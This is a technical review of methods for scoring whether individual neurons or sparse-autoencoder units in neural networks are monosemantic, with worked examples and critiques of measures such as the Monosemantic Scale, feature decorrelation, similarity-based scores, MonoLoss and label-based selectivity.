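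The score also depends on which probing inputs are chosen, though they need no labels. A neuron with only two values, on for French texts and off for all others, would score 8 on French texts if one text in nine is French, and 99 if one in a hundred is. If 90% of the texts are French, it would score 0.11 on the French texts and 9 on the others, so it would look like a detector for non-French text.

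One could score a whole neuron by averaging the *squares* of its scores. This gives the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavily a distribution depends on rare extreme values. Kurtosis does differ between neurons, but for the on-off neurons without noise it is about 8 for the common feature and 198 for the five rare ones, so it has the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues tested the scale against sparse probing in 2025, they instead averaged a neuron's scores separately for each labelled feature and kept the highest average. This produces a usable score for each neuron, but it again requires the feature list and the labels, and they acknowledge that such analyses rely heavily on the feature dataset.

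### When rare activation would mean a single feature

Wang and colleagues implicitly answer this objection in their second premise. They argue that datasets keep growing and covering more types of features, so any one feature turns up rarely. If that is right, a neuron that encodes one feature should seldom be active, and less often than a neuron that encodes many.

Rare activation does correlate with monosemanticity if features are about equally common, seldom occur together and activate their neurons in similar ways. A neuron that encodes $q$ features, each present in a fraction $r$ of the inputs, is then active on a fraction $qr$ of them and scores $(1-qr)/qr$. With $r$ at 0.1%, the score is 999 for one feature, 499 for two and 199 for five, so it would be a good guide to the number of features.

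Features differ greatly in how common they are, though. Research on superposition in toy models, as summarised by Gurnee and colleagues, suggests that networks tend to dedicate neurons to the most common and important features and represent rarer ones with shared neurons. Monosemantic neurons would then be active more often and get *lower* scores. Gurnee and colleagues' own examples fit this pattern. The neurons that looked monosemantic responded to whole contexts, such as French text, while the clearly polysemantic ones responded to two-word phrases, most of which are rare.

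The number of phrases matters too. If a neuron responded to a hundred phrases at 0.1% each, it would be active on 10% of the inputs and score 9, the same as the neuron for one common feature. If it responded to two hundred, it would score 4 and correctly rank below the single-feature neuron. So whether a high score is evidence of monosemanticity depends on how common the features are and how many of them share a neuron, and we can't determine either from the score alone.

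### Reading superposition from weights and biases

Gurnee and colleagues use a measure that needs no feature list, labels or probing inputs. It multiplies the length (norm) of a neuron's input weights by the neuron's bias, a constant that many networks add to the weighted sum before applying the activation function. They take a very negative product as a sign of superposition.

The reasoning starts from a small model in which $n$ features share two dimensions and exactly one feature is present at a time. The features sit at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$, like the pentagon in the toy models described earlier:

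$$w_i=\alpha\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{n}\right)$$

A layer of $n$ units then has to recover which feature is present. Unit $j$ has the weights $w_j$ and the bias $b$, so when feature $i$ is present, it outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n}+b\right)$$

The correct unit should output 1 and all the others 0. Its nearest neighbours on the circle are the most likely to fire by mistake, so it is enough to bring their input down to zero:

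$$\alpha^2+b=1,\qquad \alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}+b=0$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)},\qquad b=\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n)-1}$$

As more features share the circle, neighbouring features point in more similar directions. The weight vectors have to be longer to distinguish them, and the bias has to be more negative to cancel the interference in neighbouring units.

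Gurnee and colleagues give the expression for $b$ as the value of the whole product, but it is the bias alone. The product also includes the norm $\alpha$, so one has to divide the expression by $\sqrt{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}$:

| Features $n$ | Weight norm $\alpha$ | Bias $b$ | Norm × bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.69 |

Both the bias and the product fall as $n$ grows, so the slip does not affect the argument.

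Gurnee and colleagues calculated the product for every neuron in the Pythia models, and the early layers clearly differed. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest. This agrees with their probing results, since they had found the neurons for two-word phrases in early layers and most context neurons in middle ones.

However, the product has a basic flaw as a measure of whether a particular neuron is polysemantic. In the small model, each feature has its own unit, which fires only for that feature. With ten features, the product is −9.69 even though all ten units are monosemantic. The superposition is in the two-dimensional space that the units read from. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and say they expect similar weights when there are fewer neurons than features. They add that something other than superposition could explain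 the weights they found, and that some forms of superposition may not produce such weights.

The product also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights does not change what the network computes, but it makes the product four times as large. The Monosemantic Scale avoids this problem because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same number leaves $\phi$ unchanged.

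The measure does not work for some models. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that Llama models have no biases in these layers, so the product would be zero for every neuron. A Llama neuron also has two sets of input weights, because it multiplies two weighted sums, one of which passes through an activation function and acts as a gate. The small model does not show which set to use.

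### Correlation between activations

Yan and colleagues wanted a proxy that would work for Llama, so they returned to using activations. They run a sample of texts through the model and compare a whole layer's activation vectors for different texts. Their measure, feature decorrelation, is 1 minus the cosine similarity of these vectors. It is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if they point in the same direction.

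The justification comes from a linear toy model by Elhage and colleagues. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in the space of activations, and the amount of superposition is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\left(W_i\cdot W_j\right)^2$$

If there is no superposition, the directions are perpendicular, and $W^\top W$ is a diagonal matrix $D$. The activations are $Z=WX$, where each column of $X$ lists the features of one input. Yan and colleagues also assume that $X^\top X=I$, meaning that the inputs have unit length and are perpendicular to each other. From this they derive

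$$Z^\top Z=X^\top W^\top WX=X^\top DX=D$$

The off-diagonal entries of $Z^\top Z$ compare the activations for different inputs, so if they are all zero, the decorrelation is 1.

The last step, from $X^\top DX$ to $D$, needs more than the stated assumptions. It is valid if, for example, $D$ is a multiple of $I$, which means that the network represents all features equally strongly. Take a network that does not, with 1 and 3 on the diagonal of $D$, and two inputs that each involve both features:

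$$X=\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top DX=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs are perpendicular and there is no superposition, but the two activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

The activation vectors of real texts are also unlikely to be perpendicular, because texts share features. Suppose three neurons detect French, law and cookery. A French legal text activates them as (1, 1, 0) and a French recipe as (1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is again 0.5 even though all three neurons are monosemantic, so low decorrelation may just mean that the texts are alike.

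High decorrelation can be misleading too. For example, a layer with two neurons might produce the activations (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "car". Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the vectors are still perpendicular, so the decorrelation is still 1. Rotating a whole layer never changes its cosine similarities, so decorrelation can't show whether features line up with neurons. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a layer can have room for all its features and still have polysemantic neurons if the features lie along other directions. An activation function makes such a rotation less likely, for the reasons given earlier, but decorrelation can't be used to rule it out. It also gives one number for the whole layer, so it can't be used to score individual neurons.

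Yan and colleagues support their proxy mostly by showing that it agrees with other proxies. When they trained models on human preferences, decorrelation in Llama 2 7B changed from layer to layer in much the same way as the product of weights and bias did in GPT-2 models. They had to compare different models because the product is not available for Llama. Training with a penalty on correlated activations also increased the variance across the neurons in a layer, which they interpret as fewer neurons being active at a time.

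To examine meaning more directly, they listed the vocabulary tokens most closely associated with the leading neurons of a Llama model trained with this penalty. In early layers the tokens were mostly fragments of words. In the last layer of the version trained on toxic text, they included "killed", "attacked" and "injured". This compares layers of one model, and later layers may well have more readable tokens even without the penalty, because they are closer to the model's output.

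## Scoring a neuron by how alike its activating inputs are

A neuron that encodes one rare feature and a neuron that encodes five features can have almost the same activation values, so they are hard to tell apart from those values alone. Comparing the inputs that activate each neuron helps, because those inputs have something in common only if the neuron encodes a single feature. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), based on more than 130,000 human responses, also reports no meaningful relation between how sparsely a neuron activates and how interpretable it is.

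Another family of label-free scores therefore compares the activating inputs with one another. These scores need no feature list, but they do need probing inputs and a measure of how alike two inputs are, which usually comes from a separate neural network.

### The similarity-based monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed such a score for image networks:

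1. Run a large, varied set of images through a separate encoder. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
2. Record the neuron's activation on each image and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the results $\tilde a_n$.
3. Average the similarities over all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations:

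$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

A pair of images counts heavily only if both activate the neuron strongly. With this weighting, researchers also don't have to choose how many top images to compare. Pach and colleagues' encoder was usually DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

In an invented example, the four inputs are two parrots, a phone and a beach. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. One neuron responds to parrots, with activations of 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on the inputs in that order. Another responds to parrots and phones, with activations of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.

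| Pair | Similarity | Weight for the parrot neuron | Weight for the parrot-and-phone neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot A, parrot B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Parrot A, phone | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Parrot B, phone | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Any pair with the beach | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 0.739 / 1.09 = **0.68** | 0.872 / 2.42 = **0.36** |

In an earlier version of the paper by Pach and colleagues, the formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a neuron active on only 1% of the images could never score above about 0.0001, so the later formula is the better one to implement.

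Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed people two sets of 16 images, each containing the images that most activated one neuron or autoencoder unit, and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Seventy-one people took part, and each of the 1,000 questions went to three of them. The majority picked the set with the higher score on 82.8% of the questions. Agreement was 56.6%, hardly better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

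The overall agreement depends on the mix of questions. The researchers spread the questions fairly evenly over small and large score differences, but most scores within a layer are close together, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower.

### Sparse autoencoders

Pach and colleagues wanted the score mainly to compare a network's own neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, a vector $v$, turns them into a usually longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero, and tries to rebuild $v$ from it:

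$$z=\sigma\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\top(v-b)\right),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top z+b$$

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is ReLU and training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the units' activity, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from few units. If the layer stores many features in superposition and any one input contains only a few of them, the autoencoder can keep both penalties low by giving each feature its own unit.

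Pach and colleagues used two variants. BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a limit, keeping only the most active units, about $K$ per input on average. Matryoshka autoencoders arrange the units in nested groups and require each group to rebuild the vector by itself. This encourages the units in the smallest group to learn broad features.

The procedure does not produce feature names, so researchers add them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate a unit or by having a language model describe them. Pach and colleagues called one unit the "pencil neuron" after looking at the images that activated it.

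Wang and colleagues nevertheless group this work with methods that need a predefined feature set. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) similarly describes dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, as a method "where features are predefined". But researchers fix the *number* of units in advance, not the features. In the survey's example, an autoencoder learned from a small language model's activations on 8 billion data points, and larger autoencoders found finer features. This requires a great many probing inputs, but no list of features or labels.

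Wang and colleagues' practical complaint is more justified, because an autoencoder fits only one version of a network and retraining it at every step of the network's training would be far too slow. An autoencoder also produces new units instead of identifying which of the network's own neurons are monosemantic. Researchers often reintroduce labels to evaluate these units, as in SAEBench's sparse probing tests.

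### Neurons compared with learned units

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of CLIP's image encoder. These are the scores for its last layer, using Matryoshka autoencoders and two different encoders to judge similarity:

| Units scored | Average (DINOv2) | Best (DINOv2) | Average (CLIP) | Best (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder, same size | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
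| Autoencoder, 4 times as large | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder, 64 times as large | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The learned units score higher throughout. About 90% of the units in the same-sized autoencoder beat the original neurons, so the improvement does not come only from having more units. The average unit still scores far lower than the best ones. A score of 1.00 requires images that the encoder represents almost identically, so a unit with that score may simply respond to a few near-duplicates.

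An original neuron can also score low because its resting activation is above its minimum, even if it responds to a single feature. Suppose a neuron rests halfway between its lowest and highest values and rises to the highest for the 1% of images that show a parrot. After rescaling, every other image still has an activation of 0.5. Only 0.04% of the total weight then falls on pairs of parrot images, so the score is practically the average similarity of all pairs of images. Even if the neuron rested at 0.05, parrot pairs would have only 3% of the weight. An autoencoder unit avoids this problem because it outputs exactly zero on most images.

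The results suggest that this happened. The original neurons in each layer had almost identical scores, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Scores that reflected differences in meaning would probably vary more. These "neurons" were also coordinates of the residual stream or of a linear projection, neither of which has a privileged basis, so the comparison provides little evidence about neurons that come straight after a ReLU.

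Limiting autoencoders to fewer active units raised their scores but reduced how much of the layer's activity they explained. With $K=1$, the average score was 0.37 and the autoencoder explained 31% of the variance in the layer's activations. With $K=50$, the average score was 0.07 and it explained 75%. An autoencoder can therefore have very coherent units even if it misses most of what the layer represents.

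The score also favours narrow features over broad ones. Photographs of koalas resemble each other more than photographs of animals do, so a koala neuron will score higher than an animal neuron even if both are perfectly monosemantic. When Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on pictures of plants, animals and other organisms, the average score rose from 0.06 in the first group of units to 0.24 in the last. They take this as confirmation that the last group contains the most specialised units. Because broad features score lower, a low score could mean that a neuron encodes either one broad feature or several unrelated ones.

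### The machine interpretability score

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated a test that researchers had previously given to people. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely activate it, then say which of two new images activates it more. This is easy if the neuron responds to something they can recognise.

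The automated version replaces the participants with DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned on human judgements of which images look alike. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the two sets of example images, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the new images with high and low activations, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity of an image to a set. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

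and the machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues set $\alpha$, which controls how confident the answers are, using 5% of the neurons that people had already rated. They report a value of 0.16. With cosine similarities, multiplying by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.66, yet some neurons scored 0.99, so the calculation presumably divides by it.

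The scores correlated with human performance at 0.80 across 767 neurons from nine models. Each human rating came from only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the resulting noise would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. To test predictions for neurons that nobody had rated, in two networks they picked the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring neurons and gave the task to 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen neurons in between.

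Automation let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

A high machine interpretability score is weaker evidence of monosemanticity than a high similarity-based score. Suppose a neuron's top images are half parrots and half phones, with the same similarities as before, and its low-activation images are unrelated to everything. A new parrot picture has an average similarity of 0.45 to the top images and 0.1 to the others. With both similarities divided by 0.16, the probability of a correct answer is 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a neuron that responds only to parrots. The similarity-based score drops much further, from 0.80 to about 0.45. People can also answer correctly when a neuron has several meanings, since they only need to recognise one of them in the new image.

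This may help explain why the two scores lead to different conclusions about sparse autoencoders. In an exploratory test on image models, Zimmermann and colleagues found "no systematic difference" between a layer's original units and those of two kinds of autoencoder. Their score uses only the extremes of a neuron's activations, while the score of Pach and colleagues uses the whole range and penalises neurons that are never fully inactive. The result of Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoder units also depended on whether they looked at the highest activations or the full range. However, the image studies used different networks and autoencoders, so other explanations are possible.

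### Factual knowledge in language models

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with autoencoder units in two Gemma 2 models, using a dataset of facts that each link a subject to an answer through a relation. For each fact, the researchers selected strongly active units and measured three things.

Chen and colleagues first measured how ablation changed the probability of the correct answer. Setting the selected autoencoder units to zero lowered it by about 85%, nearly twice as much as ablating neurons did. These units were learned from the residual stream after the MLP layer. Units learned from the MLP activations themselves, which are more directly comparable to neurons, had a slightly smaller effect. The procedure may exaggerate the difference between autoencoder units and neurons, because ablating a unit involved replacing the model's activations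 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and reconstruction errors can also lower the probability.

They then had GPT-4o mini predict the units' activations, a variant of the simulation test that OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL. The average score was about 0.6 for autoencoder units and roughly a quarter of that for neurons. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that structural shortcuts in the evaluation data can inflate automated scores like these, so differences in interpretability may not explain the whole gap.

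Chen and colleagues used labels to test monosemanticity. They chose five relations and found the units associated with facts involving them. They then ran sets of 2,591 facts through the model, raising the share that involved the five relations from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The autoencoder units' activations rose steadily with this share. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their activations changed little between 60% and 100%.

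This is good evidence that the autoencoder units are more selective for the chosen relations. It is weaker evidence that each unit has only one meaning, because the test pools many units and five relations, so a unit that responded to two of the five would still do well on it.

Pach and colleagues instead tested whether changing a unit has the effect expected from the images that activate it. They altered single autoencoder units in the image encoder of LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. In 42% of cases, raising a unit's activation introduced its concept and the model still followed the prompt, compared with 36% for a standard method that does not use an autoencoder. The effects were sometimes broader than expected, as when a unit for golden retrievers could make the model write about dogs in general.

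### Training networks to raise the score

The similarity-based score is slow to compute directly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to get exactly the same result in a single pass. With $h_n$ as the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1, they keep three running sums for each neuron:

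$$u=\sum_n\tilde a_n,\qquad r=\sum_n\tilde a_n^2,\qquad w=\sum_n\tilde a_n h_n$$

Squaring $u$ produces every product $\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$ twice, plus the squares in $r$. The squared length of $w$ does the same for the products multiplied by their similarities. Subtracting the squares therefore leaves what the formula needs:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2-r}{u^2-r}$$

For the parrot neuron above, $u=2.0$ and $r=1.82$, so $u^2-r=2.18$. This is twice the total weight of 1.09, and the numerator doubles as well.

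A typical use would be scoring 8,192 units. In a benchmark with 65,536 images, the new method took 1.2 seconds and the old one about 25 minutes, a speed-up of more than 1,200 times.

This method is fast enough to use during training. MonoLoss adds a penalty of $\lambda(1-\overline{\mathrm{MS}})$ to the usual training loss, where $\overline{\mathrm{MS}}$ is the average score of the active units on the current batch. In one autoencoder, this lengthened each pass through the training data by 4%, from 6.8 to 7.1 seconds. With the old method of computing the score, a pass took almost 19 minutes, 159 times as long as with the new one.

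Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. This is the unit's precision for that class, so it requires labels, but MonoLoss itself does not use them. These are their results for BatchTopK autoencoders on ImageNet, without and with MonoLoss:

| Image encoder | Average score | Class purity | Variance explained |
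|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.46 | 85% → 84% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 85% → 85% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.25 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.72 | 79% → 76% |

Purity rose in all twelve combinations of image encoder and autoencoder design, though in the simplest design it stayed below 0.08. The examples also became more coherent at low activations. Without MonoLoss, one unit responded to polar bears and ice at its highest activations and to sports and food at lower ones. After training with MonoLoss, the unit in the same position responded mostly to bears across its activation range.

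A network can also raise the average score in less useful ways. Inactive units do not count towards the average, and with the strongest penalty on SigLIP2, nearly 40% of the units scored zero. When the researchers applied the loss directly to the last layer of an image classifier, the classifier overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They avoided this by adding an extra layer and applying the loss there. In one comparison of two similarly ranked neurons, the one trained without MonoLoss was active on 2,837 images and the one trained with it on 73. The second neuron may be purer, but it may also just encode something narrower.

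The benefit to the classifiers was small. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.3% to 80.9% at the highest of four penalty strengths and fell very slightly at the other three.

### The encoder's judgement of what is alike

All these results depend on which inputs the encoder represents as similar. With an encoder that mainly captures objects, a neuron for watermarks could score low, because the watermarked photographs may show entirely different things. A neuron that responds to two different things could score high if the encoder doesn't distinguish them. As with model-written descriptions, the method relies on another model's training instead of a feature list. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest combining several encoders.

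Scores depend on the encoder. CLIP's original neurons score about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with CLIP, so a score means little unless the encoder is known. The conclusions are more stable, since learned units score higher than the original ones with either encoder. In Pach and colleagues' study, scores from both encoders also matched human judgments about equally well.

The choice of similarity measure matters more for individual neurons than for averages over whole models. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older measures, the correlation with human performance on single neurons fell from 0.80 to 0.70 with one and 0.50 with the other. For whole-model averages, all three measures had correlations of about 0.98. A mediocre encoder may therefore be adequate for comparing models but not for deciding whether a particular neuron is monosemantic.

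If an encoder's similarity scores agree with people's judgments, it is reasonable to use it to find neurons that people can understand. That agreement is less reassuring if the network uses a distinction that people overlook and encoders don't capture.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, avoids an outside encoder by using the network's own representations. Foote multiplies each of a neuron's inputs by its weight but does not add up the products. The resulting list is the neuron embedding of the input:

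$$e=h\odot w$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the layer, $w$ contains the neuron's input weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose $w=(3,3,0)$, and two texts give $h=(1,0,5)$ and $h=(0,1,5)$. These vectors have a cosine of 0.96, but only because of the third entry, which has zero weight. The texts activate the neuron equally, one through the first entry and the other through the second, so their neuron embeddings, $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, have a cosine of 0.

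Foote applied this to GPT-2 small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 texts that produced at least 75% of its maximum activation, then grouped them by the similarity of their neuron embeddings. One neuron's texts formed six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had a main behaviour and a rare one, with almost 50 times as many texts for the main one. Someone reading only the top few texts would probably have considered it monosemantic. Across the model, neuron embeddings gave tighter and better separated clusters than the incoming vectors did.

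The number of clusters, or the average distance between texts, can then measure polysemanticity. But the number of clusters depends on when one stops merging them, and related clusters may be parts of a single broader feature.

Neuron embeddings also depend on the choice of coordinates. The layer's input comes from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so rotating the coordinates should make no difference. But rotating the first two coordinates in the example by 45 degrees turns $w$ into $(4.24,0,0)$ and the incoming vectors into $(0.71,-0.71,5)$ and $(0.71,0.71,5)$. Both neuron embeddings are now $(3,0,0)$, so two texts whose embeddings had nothing in common now have identical ones. Using the network's own numbers removes the need for an outside encoder, but the definition of similarity is still somewhat arbitrary.

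*MonoQPM* (2026) instead judges units by how useful they are for prediction. It splits the features of an image classifier into narrower concepts and tests whether this makes the classifier a more efficient conformal predictor, which gives a set of possible classes with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. If splitting a feature helps, the feature probably combined several concepts. The method needs no encoder to compare images and no list of concepts, but it needs class labels and detects only mixtures that matter for telling the classes apart.

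## Whether label-free scores agree with labelled data

The Monosemantic Scale measures how unusual an activation is, and a similarity-based score measures how similarly another network represents the inputs that activate a neuron. Neither measures monosemanticity directly, so these scores are useful only if they identify the neurons that researchers would have found with labels. Wang and colleagues conceded in their 2025 follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, that their scale still had not been validated experimentally, and they tried to validate it.

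### The 2025 test of the Monosemantic Scale

Wang and colleagues first used labelled data to select neurons. They ran sparse probing on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and took the top ten neurons. The labels came from three of Gurnee and colleagues' collections (natural languages, programming languages and document sources), each with nine features.

For each selected neuron and its feature $\ell$, the scale's value $\phi$ was averaged separately over the inputs with the feature, giving $\phi_\ell$, and over all other inputs. The average was clearly higher on the inputs with the feature.

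They then picked ten neurons at random for comparison. A random neuron has no known feature, so they averaged $\phi$ for each of the nine labels and kept the highest average. Even with this advantage, the random neurons mostly scored well below the probed ones.

The one exception was the 70-million-parameter model, in which the random neurons scored higher than the probed ones on programming languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the probing, because the selected neurons in that model had unusually low F1 scores and may not have been monosemantic. That is plausible, but it means they resolved the disagreement between the scale and the labels by doubting the labels.

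### Why the test works in only one direction

The result is less surprising than it looks. If $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activations on inputs with the feature, then

$$\phi_\ell=\frac{(\mu_\ell-\bar z)^2+\sigma_\ell^2}{S^2}$$

Sparse probing looks for neurons whose activations differ clearly between inputs with and without the feature. For such a neuron, $\mu_\ell$ is usually far from the overall mean $\bar z$, so $\phi_\ell$ is usually high. The test usefully confirms that $\phi$ rises when a known monosemantic neuron fires, but a very different result was unlikely.

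Someone using the scale without labels has the opposite problem, because they see a high $\phi$ and want to know whether the neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons, of which 10 are monosemantic, and all 10 score high. If 5% of the other neurons also score high, only 10 of about 112 high-scoring neurons are monosemantic. A comparison with ten random neurons could easily miss this, since at a rate of 5% there is a 60% chance that none of the ten would score high.

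Averaging by label also hides the scores that matter most. The neuron in the earlier example encodes five unrelated rare features and scores 199 when it fires. If those features are spread evenly over the nine languages, its average for every language is about 1, so in this test it would look like a neuron with no special feature. The method does not average by label during training, so this neuron would be among the first it suppresses.

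### The False Killing Rate

Wang and colleagues came closer to the practical question when they had to decide how many neurons to suppress. Suppressing too few has little effect, and suppressing too many damages polysemantic neurons, which they want to keep. They therefore defined the False Killing Rate. For each neuron $j$, they find the label $\ell_j^*$ with the highest average $\phi$. They then take all activations whose $\phi$ is above a threshold $\tau$ and count how many occur on inputs without that label:

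$$\mathrm{FKR}=\frac{\text{activations with }\phi\ge\tau\text{ on inputs without }\ell_j^*}{\text{all activations with }\phi\ge\tau}$$

This starts from high scores and then checks the labels, which is the right direction. When they set the threshold to suppress 1% of the neurons in the 70-million-parameter model, the rate depended heavily on the dataset:

| Labels | Texts | False Killing Rate |
|---|---|---|
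| Natural language | 28,084 | 5.2% |
| Source of the document | 8,413 | 21.8% |
| Programming language | 5,397 | 67% |

If the nine labels in a collection were equally common, a score unrelated to them would give a rate of roughly 89%. The figure for natural languages is therefore good evidence that high values of $\phi$ usually correspond to a particular language, but the figure for programming languages is much weaker evidence.

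In all six model sizes, the rate on natural languages was lowest when about 2% of neurons were above the threshold. Wang and colleagues adopted 2% as their standard setting. Training runs supported this choice only roughly, since 1% appeared best for the smallest of three models and 3% for the largest.

Errors were lowest at the 2% threshold rather than at the strictest one, so the very highest scores were less reliable than slightly lower ones. This fits poorly with $\phi$ as a measure of monosemanticity, since the strictest threshold should give the fewest errors if a higher $\phi$ always means a more monosemantic neuron. Rarity may explain the lower reliability of the top scores. A neuron that is simply on for one of nine equally common languages scores only 8, so the very highest scores must reflect something rarer than a language.

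The False Killing Rate can also be misleading for individual neurons. A neuron that responds only to numerals is monosemantic, but if numerals are equally common in all nine languages, eight-ninths of its activations count as false. A neuron that responds to two unrelated French phrases has a rate of zero, even though it is polysemantic.

Calculating the rate requires labels, because $\ell_j^*$ comes from the list. The method can suppress neurons without labels during training, but Wang and colleagues used labels to choose how many to suppress. They admit that monosemantic analysis "relies heavily on feature datasets". This applies here too, and their programming data illustrate the problem. Of the 37 neurons that detected a programming language with an F1 score above 0.9, 21 were related to Python and none to HTML or XML. Either the models represent these languages very unevenly or the dataset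 is a poor test of them.

### Labelled measures disagree with one another

Better datasets would not fully settle the matter, because researchers can use the same labels to calculate very different scores. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on more than 5,000 units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies:

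| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of monarchs among the 60 most activating images | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all monarchs that are among those 60 images | 0.05 |
| Share of false alarms at the threshold with the highest informedness | over 0.99 |

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity compares the average activation on the class, $\mu_A$, with the average on everything else:

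$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

A value of 0.92 means that the unit's average activation is about 24 times as high on monarchs as on other images. But its activation is exactly zero on more than 80% of all the images, which keeps the average for other images low even though tens of thousands of them activate it.

Informedness is recall plus the share of other images that the unit does not respond to, minus 1. It can be high despite the false alarms because monarchs appear in only 1,241 of the images. A unit that responds to one in ten of the others produces about 72,000 false alarms.

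These differences affect whole layers. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined in one layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on mean activity selectivity, but only 14 did so on precision among the top 60 images. They conclude that both measures are misleadingly high and that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no real object detectors. How strict that standard should be is debatable, but their criticism matters for the Monosemantic Scale because $\phi_\ell$ also depends on averages over a labelled class, much as mean activity selectivity does.

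Some labelled scores ask a different question altogether. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which measures whether a concept is concentrated in one unit. They use decision trees, classifiers that ask a series of threshold questions about single units:

1. Train a tree to detect the labelled concept. Its first question uses the most informative unit, and $a_0$ is the accuracy with that unit alone.
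2. Remove that unit, train a new tree, and call the accuracy of its best unit $a_1$. The local score is $2(a_0-a_1)$. It is high if no other unit can replace the first.
3. Go back to the first tree and let it use more and more units. The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over $a_0$. It is high if the extra units add little.
4. Multiply $a_0$ by the average of the local and global scores.

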